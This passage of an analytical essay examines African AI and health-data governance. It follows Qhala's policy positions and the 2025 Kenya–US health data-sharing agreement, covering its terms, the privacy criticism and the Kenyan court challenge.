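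Qhala's staff now recommend several duties of this kind. In the Qhala Trust brief on ethical AI governance, Abiero asks governments to test suppliers' claims before full deployment, require clear documentation and set up independent review bodies. She warns against copying the AI Act or the GDPR without considering local conditions. She describes Kenya's Data Protection Act and its cybercrime law as "foundational protections" while the country develops AI legislation. Her view is close to the 2024 position, except that she treats an AI law as already in development.

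Abiero's brief can be read as a more detailed version of the 2024 argument, but Wamicha's reverses that argument's order of growth first and regulation later. She wants safeguards in AI policy "from the earliest stages" of development and deployment, including assessments of an algorithm's likely impact, independent oversight and public participation. She also asks for robust data protection laws and dedicated AI oversight bodies.

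Other people wrote both briefs, so neither shows that Gitau has changed her mind. Her own later remarks are closer to Abiero's position than to Wamicha's. At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, she said that "not everybody needs a strategy" for AI and that for some countries one would be premature. She recommended a governance toolkit, launched that April, which helps officials decide whether they need a set of principles, a policy framework or a full strategy. She also asked who was drafting Africa's AI policies and whether they had the continent's interests at heart. She wanted governments to create an enabling environment and then get out of the way.

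Her example was an AI training scheme for teachers that Qhala was running in six countries. Governments had let Qhala try the scheme and asked for a report at the end. This is the M-PESA pattern on a small scale, with the report added. It is better suited to teacher training, where a failed pilot wastes some of the teachers' time, than to a system that decides who gets a loan.

By January 2026, Data2X was summarising Gitau as favouring guardrails that allow experimentation while managing real risks. This is milder than arguing that regulation should wait. But it is unclear from the summary whether the guardrails should be binding law, so she may have moved only from opposing strict rules to supporting loose ones.

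### One set of rules for the continent

Abiero also wants African countries to harmonise their data protection and cybersecurity laws through the Malabo Convention and the African Union's Data Policy Framework. To train its model in Nairobi on data from customers in Uganda and Rwanda as well, the lender would have to satisfy three countries' rules on moving data. Global Relay's *Crossborder data flows in Africa* finds broad agreement on principles but wide differences in the rules on approvals, safeguards and local storage. At least ten countries require some data to be stored domestically. A common standard would make it cheaper to serve several countries, which should appeal to Gitau, who has long worried about whether African AI products can find a big enough market.

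Coordination could also help regulators, because a small authority is more likely to get an answer from a foreign platform if a dozen others are asking the same question. Munga and Quansah describe a ministerial dialogue whose participants wanted a united African voice in global negotiations but also warned against "copy-pasting". In 2026 the continent's data protection authorities adopted a joint roadmap to 2030.

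But countries still have to put common agreements into practice. West Africa's regional bloc, ECOWAS, signed an act in 2010 requiring its members to establish data protection authorities, and by Okolo's count only nine of the fifteen had passed data protection laws by 2024. She considers the Malabo Convention's protections insufficient and wants a separate African convention on data protection, with regional blocs leading in the meantime. Kenya has yet to join the Malabo Convention, and its regulator made ratification a goal for 2025–2029, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (July & August 2025)* (2025). allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Ouest* (2026) reports that Togo's regulator says it wants to apply such agreements as well as ratify them.

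In *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, published in November 2026, Okolo, Abiero and Musoni argue that governments need to work on data infrastructure, institutions, regional coordination and accountability at the same time, which is hard to reconcile with building first and regulating later.

Gitau's company, Qhala, had a part in the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which African governments signed in Kigali on 4 April 2025. The headline of Etyang (2025), *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at Global Summit*, gives Qhala most of the credit. In the article, Etyang reports that Qhala, Smart Africa and Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution facilitated the declaration with support from the Gates Foundation, but does not say who drafted it. Gitau called the declaration timely because African AI was still "fragmented and underfunded".

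The full text, in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists 52 states, the African Union and Smart Africa as signatories. It does not mention Qhala or use the phrase "data sovereignty", which comes from Qhala's own statement, quoted in ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*. The declaration lists sovereignty among its principles, but its main commitment on data is a framework for open African data sets and open AI models in fields such as health and farming. Like the Lacuna Fund's open data sets, these could also help foreign companies.

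The signatories also promise secure and private data governance, fair benefits from African data, and rules for moving data across borders, but they set no deadlines or penalties. They say privacy protections will comply with the African Union's framework and national data protection laws, so the declaration relies on much the same guardrails as Gitau and Kitonga did. Eritrea, Liberia and Sierra Leone signed, although Ambrock lists them among the countries that had no data protection law.

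## Health data: making it usable and keeping control of it

Gitau's case for using health data starts from a shortage of specialists. In 2024 she said Africa had 3,000 pathologists for 1.5 billion people, or one for every 500,000. Pathologists examine tissue and cells, and cancer patients usually need a pathologist's diagnosis before treatment can start. The population figure is about right for the whole continent. The pathologist figure is rougher, but her argument would hold even if the count were far too low, since 5,000 pathologists would still mean one for every 300,000 people. Rural patients probably have less access than either average suggests, because specialists tend to work in big cities.

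Image-sharing would let the few pathologists serve more hospitals. A technician in Garissa could scan a biopsy slide and send the image to a pathologist in Nairobi, who could read it the same day. AI could help by sorting the queue. Suppose 200 slides are waiting and the pathologist can read 50 a day. If the pathologist reads them in order of arrival, a patient with an aggressive cancer might wait four days, but a model that flags suspicious slides could put that patient's slide among the first 50. The pathologist would still read only 50 slides a day, so other patients would wait longer, and a cancer that the model misses may go to the back of the queue.

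The pathologist has to know whose slide it is to return a diagnosis, and the patient's age and medical history help in reading it. Developers training the model don't need names, but they need thousands of slides, each with a confirmed diagnosis and preferably a note of what happened to the patient. They couldn't train it on a table of cancer cases by county.

### CEMA and the public record

Africa Tech Summit's biography of Gitau lists a platform called CEMA among her innovations. The platform gave health professionals and researchers access to government health data to use in research and turn into charts. According to the biography, CEMA's modelling informed Kenya's strategy early in the Covid-19 pandemic, though a speaker's biography is weak evidence of influence on a government. CEMA is almost certainly Qhala's Covid-19 platform, in which case it held data on infections and deaths.

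The biography does not make clear whether users saw patients' records or only totals, or who approved their access. Researchers can forecast demand for hospital beds from daily totals for each county, but to learn which patients are most likely to die, they need a separate record of each patient's age and other illnesses, which is much more intrusive.

In April 2021 Gitau sat on a panel about who owns the data from health apps, at an online event hosted by the University of Warwick. The university's *Webinar Report* merges the panellists' remarks, so hers can't be identified. The panel complained that where African rules were still developing, whoever collected the data owned it. Panellists wanted users to choose how companies used their data, but they also thought better access to records would save lives, for example when a diabetic arrives at hospital unable to speak after a road accident.

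Speakers in another session described how some people with HIV protected their privacy by giving false names, sending someone else for their medicine or going to several clinics. A researcher could easily count one of these patients as three. Poor privacy therefore harms patients and makes the data less accurate, so anyone who wants usable data has good reason to care about control.

The same session included an example from the Kenya-Tanzania border. Some women went to Kenya for antenatal care, which they considered better, and then gave birth in Tanzania, where they could get a birth certificate on the spot. Kenya's totals therefore made its antenatal care look excellent and its record on births in clinics look terrible, while Tanzania's totals gave the opposite impression. Only records that followed each woman across the border would have shown what was happening.

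Gitau's later remarks on health data are just as hard to find. DS-I Africa does not record what she said at the Data for Health in Africa meeting in August 2025.

### Testing the rules in a sandbox

Wanjiru Mburu, a digital health consultant at Qhala, has written about a way to share such data between countries. In the Datasphere Initiative's *Wanjiru Mburu on health data and the work she is leading*, she writes that policies and regulations on sharing health data hold back African health start-ups, and that differences between countries make it hard for them to grow. She calls her aim "responsibly unlocking data for all". Mburu treats as an obstacle some of the same kind of law that Gitau and Kitonga considered a sufficient guardrail.

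Her proposed remedy is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under limited or adapted rules. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, included a health innovation and data sandbox in the digital strategy it launched in March 2023. Mburu coordinated workshops for Qhala in which officials, health experts, start-ups and users worked on harmonising health policies. She expects sandboxes to let them test products and policies before wide adoption, and to speed up the assessments health systems use to decide whether a new technology is worth having.

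For the pathology service, a trial might let a few hospitals in Kenya and Uganda exchange slides for a year while both countries' regulators watched. The trial could show whether a model trained on Kenyan patients works on Ugandan ones, and which legal requirements protect patients and which only delay the work.

The safeguards Mburu describes are mostly procedural. People test the arrangement before adopting it, and patients help design it. She does not explain who would supervise a trial, whether a patient could refuse to take part, or what would happen to the data and any trained model afterwards. Those details would determine whether a sandbox protected anyone, since "limited rules" could also weaken people's rights.

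### What Kenya and the United States signed

The health agreement of 4 December 2025 raised these questions for Kenya on a national scale, without a trial run first. It consists of the U.S. and Kenyan governments' *Cooperation Framework* (2025), which covers money, staff, medicines and targets, and a separate Data Sharing Agreement, which governs the data Kenya provides. People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement* (2025) dates the Data Sharing Agreement to 8 December, but KELIN's *Joint CSO Advocacy on Kenya USA Health Framework* (2025), an advisory from a Kenyan health rights group, gives 4 December for both documents.

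The United States plans to contribute about $1.63 billion over five years, with annual contributions falling from $414 million in 2026 to $161 million in 2030. The $2.5 billion figure in many headlines also includes the $850 million by which Kenya pledged to increase its own health spending, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States and Kenya sign five-year, $2.5 billion health cooperation framework* (2025).

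The American money includes $175 million for data systems, which would help Kenya extend TaifaCare, its hospital record system, from 1,500 public facilities to 8,000 public and faith-based ones by 2028. The money can pay for developers, servers and cloud computing, and the plans include using AI to track disease and support clinical decisions. The two governments also intend to transfer data systems now supported by the United States to Kenya's Digital Health Agency.

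The Framework's targets indicate much of what the US government wants to know. They include the number of people on HIV treatment (1,299,672 at the start), deaths from tuberculosis and the share of children vaccinated against measles. Kenya also intends to notify the United States within a day of detecting an outbreak.

The governments agreed to list the "Covered Data Systems", the authorised users and each user's type of access. Kenya undertook, "to the maximum extent practical", not to provide individual-level or personally identifiable data, according to the text quoted in African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026). People Daily reports that Kenya keeps sole ownership and will supply login credentials "where appropriate". The United States may use the data only for activities and metrics in the Framework. Publications based on the data need Kenyan co-authors,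 and sharing any benefits requires further agreements.

Press accounts give the duration as five, seven or 25 years because they refer to different documents. The Framework is meant to last five years, and either government can leave with six months' notice. The Data Sharing Agreement lasts seven years, so Kenya could still be supplying data in 2032, two years after the planned funding ends. The 25-year figure comes from an American template for sharing disease specimens, as Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* explains. Kenya says it signed no specimen agreement, and Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists none for the country. But under the Framework, Kenya intends to continue sharing data on the pathogens it detects, subject to Kenyan law.

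The governments expect to carry out the Framework in line with both countries' laws, but under the Data Sharing Agreement Kenyan law prevails in a conflict. That priority would be difficult to enforce because the Framework creates no legal rights or obligations and leaves disagreements to diplomats. Critics cited in *US-Kenya health deal* (Obadha, 2025) object that this leaves Kenya without recourse if the arrangement fails. The disclaimer is in the Framework, while the quoted parts of the Data Sharing Agreement use the firmer word "shall". Even so, a patient whose record leaked in Washington would probably find it easier to sue the Nairobi ministry that released it.

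### Consent and secondary use

A woman who takes an HIV test at a clinic in Kisumu agrees to the test. She has no say in what her government and Washington agree about who may see the result, and no obvious way to withdraw from that agreement. This is a strong objection to sharing her record but a weak one to counting her in a national total, because no health ministry could plan its drug purchases if each patient could refuse to be counted.

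Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026), in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, focus on what happens after the data is shared. Sekalala had moderated Gitau's panel in 2021, and the other two work for KELIN. They accept that the agreement limits American use to specified purposes, as Kenya's Data Protection Act requires. But those purposes include surveillance, analytics, reporting and emergency response, so almost any use might qualify. They see no clear way for Kenya to check how the data is used, or to ensure that the United States deletes it on time and keeps it out of other data sets. They argue that ownership without such powers risks being symbolic.

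They worry most about people with HIV and tuberculosis, who may avoid testing if they think the results could reach the police or immigration officers. They want explicit barriers against such uses of health data, independent audits, and a central role for Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner in approving agreements. The webinar's account of patients giving false names makes their worry plausible.

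Munga and Mosero also warn that companies might use Kenyan data in drug research or to train AI models, with no guarantee that Kenya will share in the products. They find no binding restriction on secondary use. Under the Framework, neither government is expected to use information for other purposes without the provider's written consent. But there are exceptions for legal requirements, and the Framework as a whole is not binding, so their main point holds.

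They also doubt that the arrangement complies with Kenya's Digital Health Act of 2023, which requires health data to stay in Kenya except under prescribed conditions, such as when patients travel for treatment. Routine sharing with another government does not seem to meet those conditions. Mosero helped develop the Act and is a former deputy data commissioner, so her reading deserves some weight, although the courts will decide.

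### What "aggregated" leaves out

Kenya's health minister, Aden Duale, replied on the day of the signing that any shared data would be "de-identified and aggregated", according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025). Four days later, allAfrica reported that he had given an assurance that Kenya would share only totals, trends, performance indicators and system-level outcomes, and no identity numbers, addresses or medical histories. The Standard's *Suspect health deal* reported that Susan Burns, the American ambassador at the time, also promised that the data would be aggregated and said the two countries already had data agreements.

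The minister's two terms, de-identified and aggregated, mean different things. A de-identified record might read "woman, 34, Lamu, HIV and tuberculosis, began treatment in March". It has no name, but a neighbour could recognise her. Aggregated data would give only a total, such as the number of people on HIV treatment in Lamu County. If Kenya sends only large totals, the privacy risk is small. Small totals are riskier, because a count of one infant with HIV at a village clinic may identify the family.

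The legal researcher Shirley Genga objects in JURIST that AI can re-identify people even in aggregated data. This is a reasonable warning about small groups, but no model can recover a name from a national total alone. Munga and Mosero's evidence of re-identification concerns de-identified hospital and insurance records, which still have a separate entry for each patient. It would apply to Kenya only if the United States received such records.

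That could happen in two ways. Kenya's promise on individual data has the exception for what is "practical", and Munga and Mosero say the agreement gives access to systems that include electronic medical records. The type of access therefore matters more than the minister's description. An American official whose login shows only county totals sees much less than one who can open a patient's file, even if all the data stays on a server in Nairobi.

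Audits are the other possibility. The U.S. and Kenyan governments agreed that American auditors could get the information they need to check the figures at up to 5 percent of facilities or programmes. To confirm that a clinic has 300 people on HIV treatment, an auditor would normally compare the total with patients' records. The audits are subject to Kenyan law and need the Data Protection Commissioner's agreement. That requirement would be a real safeguard if the Commissioner insisted that auditors work inside the clinic and take no copies.

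The promise to share only totals also limits the data available for the kind of health AI Gitau hopes for. Totals are safe to send to Washington because they contain no individual patients' data, but for the same reason they cannot train a pathology model. Kenya would need separate rules for training such models, whether the developer was in California or Nairobi.

### Was the deal pragmatic?

Supporters of the agreement can point to what Kenya would lose without it. Obadha, citing World Bank data, reports that American grants had recently paid for about a fifth of Kenya's health spending. Under the Framework, the United States was to fund 28,668 health workers in 2026 and almost half of that year's $201 million budget for medicines and other supplies. The Framework also planned for Kenya to take over most of these costs by the end of the decade, which could leave it less desperate in the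 next negotiation.

ICTworks, a blog on technology in development, argues that data sovereignty requires economic security, because a government that urgently needs money cannot bargain well. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) cites the same imbalance in bargaining power as a reason for concern that the United States is using health aid to get sensitive data on favourable terms.

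Kenya signed out of need, but that does not mean it had to accept every term, and it did avoid the specimen agreement. Zimbabwe rejected its own deal over data sharing, and Zambia held out for months before signing in October 2026. Munga and Mosero note that Senegal's agreement, as announced, rules out American access to private patient data. Kenya signed first and had no such examples to follow, but its government could have published the terms beforehand.

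### The court case

Within days, Senator Okiya Omtatah and the Consumers Federation of Kenya challenged the deal in court, objecting to the privacy risks and the lack of public participation and parliamentary approval. On 11 December 2025 Justice Bahati Mwamuye suspended the deal's provisions on transferring health and personal data, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Suspends Kenya-U.S. Ksh 200B Health Cooperation Deal* (2025). On 19 December the High Court suspended the whole Framework until it could hear the case, and in January the attorney general went to the Court of Appeal.

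Reports differ on when the suspension ended. *Kenya-US Health Cooperation Deal Worth Ksh 207 Billion Now Takes Effect* (Kamau, 2026) says that the Court of Appeal had lifted it by June, and Africanews' *Despite outrage, Kenya and U.S. launch $1.6 billion health programme* (2026) describes the launch that month. But allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported in October that three appeal judges had set aside the orders of 19 December. A temporary stay in the spring followed by a full ruling would explain both accounts.

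The appeal judges held that the public interest in keeping essential health services running outweighed the risks of letting the programme proceed. They feared irreversible harm to people who depend on it for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment. They did not decide whether the data sharing was lawful. The High Court's first order had tried to stop the data sharing without affecting the supply of medicines. The Framework makes that difficult, because Kenya acknowledges in it that the work depends on providing the data requested for reporting.

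*US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (The Rio Times, 25 November 2026) reported that the privacy case was continuing and that the American envoy, Carla Benini, described the patient data as anonymised. At the start of December, the programme could therefore operate while its legality was still undecided.

### Gitau's principles and the agreement

Gitau has made no known public comment on the agreement. If sovereignty means the ability to build, as she has suggested, the $175 million for data systems and their transfer to a Kenyan agency count in the deal's favour. Whether Kenya gains that ability would depend partly on who does the work. The Framework includes plans to use American technology and embed American standards for data governance, and Kenya could end up running systems that only foreign contractors know how to change.

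She has also proposed asking for computing capacity and training in return for African data. The deal includes money for servers and training for at least 250 outbreak-response staff a year. It does not promise to train Kenyans to build AI models or to give Kenyan researchers computing power for their own projects, so a negotiator following her proposal would have reason to ask for more.

Gitau said in 2024 that existing privacy law was sufficient. On that view, the deal would be judged by the Data Protection Act and the Digital Health Act, but both sides in the court case rely on those laws. Her stated principles do not settle whether a login from Washington counts as a transfer abroad, or whether the woman in Kisumu can keep her record out of an audit.
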